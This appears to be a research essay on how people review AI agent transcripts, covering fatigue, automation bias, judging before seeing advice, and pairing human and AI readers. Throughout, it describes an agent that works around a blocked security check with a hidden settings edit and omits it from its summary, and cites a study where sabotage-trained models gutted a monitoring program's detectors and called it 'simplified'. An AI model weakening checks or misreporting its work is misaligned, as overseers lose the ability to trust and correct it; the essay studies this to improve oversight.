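| Meuter and Lacherez, airport | Up to 30 minutes | Stable | From 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, above 5.4 bags a minute |
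| Buser and colleagues, airport | Up to 60 minutes | No significant fall | Fell |
| Latscha and colleagues, airport | About 20 minutes | Fell slightly | Fell a little more |
| *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, simulation | 60 minutes | No fall | Not compared |
| Ghylin and colleagues, laboratory | 4 hours or 1,000 images | Fell | Not compared |

Pace and session length help explain why performance stayed stable in some studies and fell in others. Screeners' performance drops little or not at all over about half an hour at a comfortable pace. It drops more when they are hurrying, and there is some evidence that it drops more over several hours. If transcript reviewers are similar, a daily quota could do more harm than a long shift. A company that gives each reviewer twice as many logs because its agent runs have doubled creates the time pressure under which screeners got worse.

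In the study by Buser and colleagues, differences between individual screeners explained about 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, pace, date and hour of the day combined.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Mammography is slower work than baggage screening, at about a minute per case, and readers set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed the decisions of 360 specialists in England who read mammograms from more than a million women. The rate at which the specialists found cancer did not fall significantly over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break. Their average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55, and they recalled 3.2% of women for further tests, down from 4.7%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

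The people still working late in a session may differ from those who stopped early, which makes Anthropic's figures on permission prompts hard to interpret. To address this problem, the researchers in this study repeated their analysis using only sessions above a given length, for a range of lengths, and saw the same drop in recalls and reading time. In a trial that supplied the data, pairs of specialists read the same batches in opposite orders. The drop appeared in both orders, so it wasn't simply due to easier cases coming later.

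The English data are compatible with a modest fall in detection, even though the study found no statistically significant one. For every five additional cases, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a drop in the odds of about 8%, with a range from a drop of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which found that detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for 100 cases is a fall of about 4%. The two studies may therefore have observed a similar effect, although only the Norwegian result was statistically significant.

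Speeding up may reduce accuracy more for transcript reviewers than for mammogram readers. Experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram contains something abnormal, and this first impression can guide a shorter search. Nobody can take in a 58-step log at a glance. A reviewer who cuts a quarter off the reading time has to skip or skim something, probably the agent's routine-looking edits.

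### Rest, a different task or a different person

Organizations often rotate people who do tiring work. Rotation can mean that a reviewer rests, switches to another task for a while, or hands over to a colleague, and these may have different effects.

Evidence that breaks improve performance is mixed. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, one group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening and the other worked for an hour without a break. Breaks made the work less distressing but did not improve performance. Buser and colleagues describe an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which novices took 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and all three groups performed about equally well. Breaks have reduced the decline in performance over time in several laboratory vigilance tasks, though not in all of them.

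In the mammography data, the share of women that specialists recalled rose to 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, compared with 5% at the start of a working day, and then fell again as they read on. They did not find measurably more cancers after a break, so it seems mainly to have made them more willing to report. A break might therefore help a transcript reviewer who has stopped raising doubtful steps, though it could also lead to more false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers choose their own breaks and protecting them from interruptions. That also seems reasonable for people reading logs, at least until someone tests a fixed schedule.

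The evidence for changing tasks is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. They cite Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), who studied people who monitored an automated system and sometimes took over its work, and Cummings and colleagues (2013), who studied boredom and distraction among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. They also cite a laboratory study, Helton and Russell's *Rest is best* (2015), in support of breaks, and US limits on pilots' duty hours in support of dividing long tasks into shifts.

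None of these sources involves agent logs, though they are sensible places to look. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without running a trial, and there seems to be no published trial of rotation among transcript reviewers. Airport screeners who leave the X-ray machine may either rest or search bags by hand, and the airport studies don't compare the two, so they don't substitute for such a trial.

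As a simple form of rotation, reviewers could alternate blocks of grading with blocks of anomaly passes. This would give them some variety without making them do both jobs on the same reading. But they might carry habits from one block into the next and spend the first few anomaly passes checking whether the code is correct. A company could test this by planting similar cases early and late in each block.

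In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney of WorkWise Solutions recommends rotating AI reviews among teams and occasionally using outside experts, who lack the familiarity that breeds complacency. The article cites no trial of either idea. When each log has only one reader, reassigning logs doesn't by itself raise a team's average hit rate. If one reviewer catches 40% of anomalies and another catches 60%, swapping half their logs leaves the average at 50%, unless the change makes them more alert. Rotation does prevent the weaker reviewer from being the only person who ever looks at a particular agent.

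### Changing reviewers partway through a log

A screener can hand over after any bag because the bags are unrelated. Handing over partway through a transcript is riskier because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Suppose the invoice agent's first reviewer stops just after the security check blocks the commit. The second reviewer starts with a one-line edit to a settings file and has no reason to connect it with a password. Both reviewers miss the anomaly even though they read their own parts carefully.

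The first reviewer could leave a note, but would have to realize the blocked commit was worth mentioning. Blocked commits and failed tests are common in logs, and most aren't followed by misbehavior. A note can also pass on a mistake, such as the agent's guess about test data.

At the pace of SHADE-Arena's annotators, a transcript takes 103 minutes to review, so changing reviewers every 20 minutes would mean five such handovers. If each new reviewer spent ten minutes rereading earlier steps, the total would rise to 153 minutes. The screening studies found little decline at a comfortable pace, so it makes more sense to let one person finish an ordinary log, with breaks, and to change reviewers between logs.

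Some runs are too long to review in one sitting. Those in which Claude models broke into outside systems lasted 10 to 34 hours. The same reviewer could read such a log over several days, or a new one could take over at the end of a subtask and reread the last stretch. Rereading ten steps would be enough to catch the invoice agent's edit, but not an agent that weakens a check in its first hour and exploits it in its ninth. Software could also give each new reviewer a list of every check that has blocked the agent so far, including any the previous reviewer thought unimportant.

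## How trust in agents and automated checks reduces scrutiny

A well-rested reviewer with a short log can still miss the invoice agent's settings edit if the agent has done good work for months, or if an automated monitor has already cleared the run. Researchers who study pilots and other people who supervise machines call these problems automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one should and so missing its failures, as when a reviewer never opens step 37 because this agent is usually fine. Automation bias means giving a system's output too much weight, either by following wrong advice or by overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. A reviewer who opens step 37, sees that the monitor marked it harmless and moves on is showing automation bias. In practice the two overlap a good deal.

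### Experiments with simulated flights

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic experiment on complacency. People steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which people were supposed to catch. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching its failures. But when people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures efficiently however reliable the system was.

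Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, also concludes that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone grading the rounding fix while watching for misbehavior has competing tasks too, which is another reason to check for anomalies in a separate pass. This argument is only suggestive, though, because the gauges were simpler to watch than a log is to read.

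The standard experiment on automation bias is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was very reliable, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action, although the students' instruments were always right. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task than those who had it.

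*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a summary of this line of research, reports that people with an aid did modestly better than people without one on the events the aid handled correctly, and worse only where it failed. A company that measured average performance on ordinary events would therefore have concluded that the aid was a success.

### Why checking less is often reasonable

Reviewers can be right to read less carefully as an agent improves. Suppose that skimming a transcript takes 10 minutes and catches 20% of anomalies, while careful reading takes 40 minutes and catches 60%. Reading 1,000 transcripts carefully takes 500 more hours than skimming them. If 20 of them contain an anomaly, careful reading catches 8 more, at about 60 extra hours each. If only one does, careful reading catches 0.4 more on average, or one per 1,250 extra hours, which few managers would pay for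 if the anomalies were only overstated summaries.

Making bad cases rarer doesn't reduce the harm each one can do. If the invoice agent's folder held a real password and an attacker found it, the cleanup could easily take more than 1,250 hours. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people relax and the remaining failures are harder to notice.

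An agent's record also looks reliable partly because reviewers miss some of its misbehavior. A reviewer who has read 200 transcripts and found no anomalies can be 95% confident that they would report one in fewer than 1.5% of similar transcripts. But if they catch only one anomaly in five, the true rate could be as high as 7%. Most of the record also concerns the agent's competence at ordinary tasks. Two hundred correct bug fixes are good evidence that the agent can fix bugs, but rather weak evidence about what it does when a security check blocks it.

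*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that operators with a heavy workload may also stop tracking a system's reliability and fall back on their earlier judgment of it. This is a conjecture, since the study's participants had only one task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes more direct evidence that effort matters. In a randomized experiment, 2,784 people labeled data with help from suggestions they believed came from an AI, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

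### What developers accept in place of evidence

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 software developers best show where developers save this effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews for the shortcuts people take with agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All the developers used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into themes. They identified four shortcuts that developers use when reviewing finished work.

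- Developers treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
- They take passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. One said it was easier to review test results than to go through the code. Another thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skim summaries, explanations and lists of changes for anything odd. One developer checked that the work matched the agent's own stated reasoning.
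- They trust the agent on unfamiliar ground. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly what the code did. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show that some experienced users take these shortcuts, but they can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many problems are missed as a result. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents said they worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

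Each shortcut relies on a sign that usually accompanies good work. The invoice run has most of these signs, but none of them is evidence about the settings edit.

Passing tests are even weaker evidence when the agent was working toward them. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". The study asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library of reusable components. Its 222 hidden tests could check only a demonstration app that used the library, so the researchers audited the library separately.

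Summaries can mislead reviewers because the agent under review wrote them, and Transluce found that agents often oversell their work. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident in those cases.

A clean report from an automated monitor is better evidence than any of these. In the earlier example of a monitor that flags 17 of the 20 bad transcripts in 1,000, only about 0.4% of the transcripts it clears are bad, so a reviewer has good reason to relax a little. But the bad transcripts that remain are the ones the monitor classified as harmless, and they will probably look harmless to a person too.

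If a monitor shows how sure it is in order to reduce overreliance, reviewers may report misbehavior on weaker evidence and have more false alarms to check. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a randomized trial with a mock medication-checking task. Pharmacists relied too much on an AI that gave only its verdict, especially when it missed an error. When the AI displayed its uncertainty, they were more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions, even when it advised accepting them.

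### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

Reduced scrutiny would matter less if people noticed when a system became unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its answers to get worse with every block of ten recordings. It was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. In the last block, the pictures of the sound waves also came from different recordings than the sounds, as an extra clue of a malfunction.

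Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise theirs. Psychologists call this second kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they can rely on advice.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some physicians judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so harder recordings or fatigue don't explain the drop. From the second block on, the physicians were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. This fits a rule of thumb, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, that an aid may do more harm than good once its reliability drops below about 70–75%.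 In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, and the physicians' final answer matched it 42% of the time, though some of those answers would have been wrong anyway.

After 48 physicians received ten wrong answers in a row from the AI, only 6 mentioned that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. The other 30 reported no decline even when asked.

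The researchers predicted that judging first would help, but they found no sign that it did. Over the whole experiment, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the other group. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that judging first does harm.

### Why judging first worked elsewhere

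*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people followed an AI's wrong suggestions less often when they did not see them immediately. The experiment showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the other three designs combined. Those three did not differ reliably, so the experiment is better evidence for slowing people down in general than for having them decide first. Even with these designs, participants picked the right ingredient only 27% of the time when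 the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

A test with written material is closer to transcript review. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios. For each, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a quiet student took notes and finished every task, but the AI wrongly inferred from the silence that the student wasn't engaged. Trainees who made their own choices before seeing the advice copied the bad recommendations in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the two groups scored about the same (65% and 66%), although the data can't rule out that judging first lowered scores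 modestly.

| Study | What people decided | Correct when the AI was wrong, advice shown first | Correct when the AI was wrong, judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Which ingredient to replace | 8% | 27% (all three forcing designs) |
| Dong Yan | A teaching plan and the reason for it | 37% | 54% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Whether a heart sound was normal | 65% | 52% |

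*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal et al., 2024) also found that wrong AI support harmed people's judgments of defendants more when they saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards.

One possible reason the physicians didn't benefit is that they had less to go on when they rechecked a case after the AI disagreed with them. A trainee could reread the scenario and find the line about the student's notes, but a physician who replayed the recording would find a faint murmur just as hard to hear. The physicians also became less confident in their own first answers over the experiment, although their accuracy did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Those who judged first may have doubted themselves most, because the AI kept contradicting answers they had just committed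 to.

The order of the errors may matter too. The physicians' AI was nearly always right at the start, whereas the trainees got good and bad advice mixed together. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Reviewers also tend to see an agent work well, and come to trust it, before they see it fail, so the physicians' situation is more realistic in this respect. The experiment also had only 24 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

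People still move toward an AI's opinion after forming their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people assessing pathology images gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as the independent estimate they had already made. When judging first does make people resist advice, they also resist some good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their own answer 84% of the time when it was correct and 41% of the time when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different.

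Professionals may do better than most of these participants. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of experts doing realistic work reported much weaker automation bias, or none. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The physicians are only a partial exception, because many were students and no real patient depended on them.

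Transcript review seems closer to the teaching scenarios than to the heart sounds, at least on questions of fact. A reviewer can check the log to see whether the invoice agent opened the blocked file. Whether it was acceptable to skip the folder is more a matter of judgment, and a confident explanation from the agent may well persuade the reviewer.

### Hiding the agent's summary

To apply this to transcripts, a review process could hide the agent's closing summary until the reviewer has read the agent's actions and listed everything it changed. The reviewer would then compare the list with the summary. In the invoice run, a reviewer who had listed the settings edit would find it missing from the summary and have good reason to look at it again. The comparison wouldn't help a reviewer who had missed the edit, because it would be absent from both the list and the summary.

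Hiding only the summary may not be enough, because step 37 itself contains the sentence that makes the edit sound reasonable, which says the file is probably test data. A stricter version would show each action before the agent's reasoning for it and also withhold the monitor's verdict. Reviewers would then read logs more slowly and lose some context they need.

Nobody seems to have tested hiding summaries, or any other way of having reviewers judge first, on agent transcripts. Mitchell and colleagues only propose that people record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research workflow in which a person must approve each stage before the results are visible, so that knowing the results can't influence the approval, but it does not measure how the approvers behaved. The case for hiding summaries therefore rests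 on studies of judging first in other settings (meals, classrooms and heart sounds), which had mixed results.

A "show summary" button that is always available could undo the benefit, because reviewers will probably press it early. Buçinca and colleagues' participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit could also be lost if an AI sees the reviewer's notes before writing the summary, because it may repeat the reviewer's conclusions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI advice for diagnosis, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it worked independently and in 48% when the clinician had gone first, though the samples were small.

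### Independent records and written reasons

A reviewer can also check the agent's account against records that the agent didn't write, such as the list of changed files or the computer's log of commands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with raw action logs, again without testing the idea. Making the record available is unlikely to be enough. Skitka and colleagues' students still made errors with accurate instruments in front of them the whole time, and many of the physicians overlooked pictures that didn't match the sound.

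How easy the record is to check probably matters more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that audit code, cites research in which explanations increased overreliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. For the invoice run, a transcript viewer could show "file never opened" beside the agent's guess about test data, so the reviewer could see in a second or two that the agent had no basis for the guess, without searching the log.

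Warnings are easier to add but less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified simple images with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. They got 35% of those images wrong without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to overlook problems the system hadn't flagged. Reviewers make the same kind of error when they miss misbehavior in a transcript because a monitor reported no problems.

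The nearest evidence on requiring a written reason for each approval is discouraging. All the trainee teachers had to choose a reason for their plan, and those who saw bad AI advice first often adopted both its plan and its reason. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared.

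A reviewer could make the same mistake in good faith and write that the agent checked the file and found test data. That mistake would be harder to make if the form asked for the number of the step where the agent did this, because the invoice run has no such step.

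## Adding a second reader, human or AI

A company that doesn't want to depend on one reviewer's trust in an agent can have a second person, or an AI model, read the same transcript. How much this helps depends on whether the second reader catches what the first one misses. If each reader misses 40% of anomalies, together they miss 16% (40% of 40%) when their misses are independent, but still 40% when they miss the same anomalies.

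Most pairs will fall in between, even if the readers never talk to each other, because some anomalies are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the anomalies are easy and half are hard, and each reader misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reader again misses 40% overall. But 1% of the easy anomalies and 49% of the hard ones get past both readers, so the pair misses 25% overall.

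For any two readers who each miss a share m of anomalies:

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated, 1 when they are identical, and 0.375 in the example with easy and hard anomalies. It is negative when each reader tends to catch what the other misses, and the pair in this example would then miss less than 16%.

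### Why two reviewers miss the same step

Shared instructions are probably the easiest cause of overlapping misses to fix. If both reviewers of the invoice run are grading the rounding fix, neither has much reason to think about the settings edit. In the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, 3% of developers without special instructions found the password in the log. Two such developers would find it about 6% of the time if their misses were unrelated, but 46% of developers told to focus on security found it on their own.

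Shared training can have the same effect. In Robson and Tangen's study, 2 of 20 fingerprint analysts and 9 of 20 novices noticed the large gorilla. By the same arithmetic, at least one of two analysts would notice it 19% of the time, compared with about half the time for an analyst and a novice. The novices were much worse at matching prints, so this isn't a reason to have novices review agent logs. But two senior engineers who have both learned to skip one-line settings edits may be a poor pair for finding one.

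Reviewers who start from the same summary can also make the same mistake. If both begin with the agent's closing message, which doesn't mention the settings change, both can miss that change.

### Who settles a disagreement

When two readers disagree about a transcript, the rule for deciding whether to report it matters a great deal. The table covers a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them bad. Each reader catches 60% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and the readers' errors are unrelated.

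| Rule | Bad transcripts caught, out of 20 | Harmless transcripts wrongly reported, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader only | 12 | 49 |
| Report if either reader objects | about 17 | about 96 |
| Report only if both object | about 7 | about 2 |
| A third, equally good reader settles disagreements | about 13 | about 7 |

With the third reader, the team catches barely more misbehavior than one person would alone, but raises far fewer false alarms. The calculation somewhat understates the third reader's value, because that reader would normally know what the objection was. Someone told that step 37 looks odd can open the blocked file, which is much easier than finding step 37 unaided.

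Most organized breast-screening programs in Europe use some version of the last rule. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either reports a problem, the case usually goes to a consensus discussion or an arbiter, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. This step can clear women who have cancer. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, had an AI system read the mammograms of 10,889 women in Scotland alongside the usual two radiologists. Further review of cases that only the AI flagged for recall led to 11 more cancer diagnoses. Four of those 11 cases had already been through arbitration, so at least one radiologist had reported a problem that was then dismissed.

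Recalling everyone either reader flags avoids that problem but can lead to many more recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes a German simulation of this rule with one radiologist and an AI. The pair found as many cancers as two radiologists, but would have recalled up to 25% of women instead of 13%.

### Reading independently or seeing the first reader's marks

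Clinical results on adding a second radiologist are mixed. Cymek (2024) reviews several studies in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Some found a small gain in cancers detected, one found no difference, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. In a Dutch study, pairs of radiologists who read independently found slightly more cancers, with slightly more false alarms, than pairs in which the second radiologist saw the first one's verdict. Laboratory results for rare targets are mixed too. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

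Cymek's own experiments measured effort as well as detection. In the first, 60 people searched 320 noisy, mammogram-like images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. Each image was blurred except where the person moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of it they examined. Some people worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but never saw their partner's marks.

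People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, counting a target as found if either partner marked it. Pairs also raised more false alarms (3.0 per session, compared with 1.6). Nobody settled disagreements, so these figures apply to the "either reader objects" rule. The first and second inspectors in each pair individually found about 50% and 46% of the targets. If their misses had been unrelated, pairs would have found about 73%, which is close to the actual 71%, so partners missed the same targets only slightly more often than chance would predict.

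Two transcript reviewers would probably share more of their misses than two people searching noisy images for a letter E. Everyone knows what an E looks like, so people working quickly miss one mostly by chance. But if two transcript reviewers both think that skipping a folder is normal housekeeping, they will both miss the invoice agent's edit, however carefully they read.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they thought came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then stop. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. Once the marks stopped, they found 34% of the targets, close to the 36% found by people working alone. Pairs still found 67%. Seeing these marks seems to have made people quicker and more cautious,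 but it did not clearly make them miss more targets. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest loss.

### Checking less because someone else is checking

People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek found a strong case of it in an earlier study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several tasks at once, including checking an automated system's decisions. Some did the checking alone, and others shared it with a partner.

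People who shared the checking and expected only the team's results to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. The pair's combined results were no better than one person's. A 25% drop would not normally cancel the benefit of a partner. For example, two people who each find 45% of failures instead of the 60% they would have found alone should still find about 70% between them if their misses are unrelated. So either people working alone already caught nearly everything, or partners missed many of the same failures.

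The loss disappeared when participants expected to receive feedback on their own performance. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. Expecting the feedback was enough, so a company could tell both reviewers of a transcript that each will learn how they did on planted cases. A few planted cases may be enough to make reviewers feel that their own reading counts, though ranking them fairly would take many more.

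Having other work to do seems to make loafing worse. In another pair of experiments that Cymek reviews, people did quality control alongside two other tasks, and only those who saw their reliable partner's results greatly reduced their checking. Cymek also describes a study of checking documents for errors, which is closer to reading a log. The second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. A transcript reviewer has several reasons to skim if they are also grading the agent's work and can see that a respected colleague has already passed the run.

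The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five. The students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

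Both groups uncovered nearly all of every board without rushing. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked in the right places but less attentively, which is a form of automation bias.

### What a person would add to Anthropic's classifier

The experiment that gave 1,053 testers one dangerous prompt each is unusual because it shows exactly how a person's misses and an AI's overlap. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

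| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, catching six more commands. To achieve this, people would have had to answer every prompt.

Testers and the classifier missed the same commands more often than chance would predict. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, presumably because some commands looked less dangerous to both. But the testers' low hit rate matters much more than this overlap. The combined rate would still have been only 90.5% if the misses had been unrelated, but almost 96% if testers had caught 60% of what the classifier missed.

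Testers also answered without seeing the classifier's verdict. A developer who knows that a command has already passed an automated check might review it even less carefully, as the students did when they checked work after the robot.

These numbers may not hold for a reviewer whose task differs from the classifier's. The testers and the classifier both had to decide whether to let the same commands run. Anthropic says the classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The invoice agent's edit is arguably none of these, since it changes one line in the project's own settings and anyone can change it back, so the classifier might well allow it. A reviewer who reads the finished log to see what the agent did each time something blocked it would have a good chance of catching the edit, even if they were no better than the testers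 at judging shell commands.

A different task doesn't always help. A reviewer who only checks the rounding also has a different task from the classifier, but would probably add even less than the testers did.

### AI readers with a narrow task

An AI model given the same narrow instructions as a person can miss the same things. Kwan Soo Shin tested this in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (June 2026), using 64 short written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When Shin asked four models to report all clinically significant findings, they mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

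The models weren't told to leave anything out, and they usually did the nodule work-up properly. In another condition, Shin told them to report only the nodule, and none mentioned the danger, but that mostly shows they followed the instruction. Stronger models at the time differed widely on a smaller set of 24 cases. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable answer to the work-up request, although only nine cases could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always left it out. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned it, even when the instructions forbade it.

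Shin then added a second AI reader. GPT-4o-mini wrote a nodule report on each of 24 cases and left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the report and the original description, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It restored the finding in all 24 cases. On 24 other cases with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts. One disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule and two flagged missing reassuring details, but none invented an urgent finding.

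The second reader came from a different company and had a different instruction, but the instruction probably mattered more. Sonnet itself had left out about half of the dangerous findings when asked for a nodule work-up. Similarly, human code reviewers found far more security flaws when told to look for them.

A reader that succeeds in 24 of 24 cases could still have a true success rate as low as about 88%. The cases were also short descriptions, built from templates, that stated the dangerous finding outright. By contrast, an AI reading the invoice log would have to notice that the agent never opened a file, which no line of the log mentions. Other language models judged whether each answer had reported the finding, with spot checks by Shin. Newer models may also behave differently. With a false-alert rate of three in 24, an open-ended AI reader would wrongly flag about 120 of 980 harmless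 transcripts.

### A person and an automated auditor

Anthropic has tested a person and an AI working together to review agent transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. Two other versions were benign. An automated auditor tested the models in a range of invented situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts, a summary and scores for each transcript, and an overall report on each model. One researcher, Sam Bowman, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

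Bowman correctly classified all five models, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage, but the auditor lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into an overall report. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behavior.

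In one of those transcripts, a user asked the agent to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for misbehavior. The agent made two of the program's functions return empty lists, so they no longer detected anything. It then reported that the service was fixed and that it had "simplified" the detector. Like the invoice agent, it had weakened a check and given an explanation that sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't look at the edit.

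This is good evidence against relying on an AI's overall summary. It also shows a useful way to divide the work, with the AI reading and ranking every transcript and the person reading the originals at the top of the list. But Bowman's job was easier than ordinary transcript review. Three of the five models were saboteurs, so any low-prevalence effect was negligible, and Bowman's only task was to look for sabotage. Bowman also needed only a few clear examples per model. Someone who catches just one bad transcript in five still has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 bad transcripts, if the misses are unrelated.

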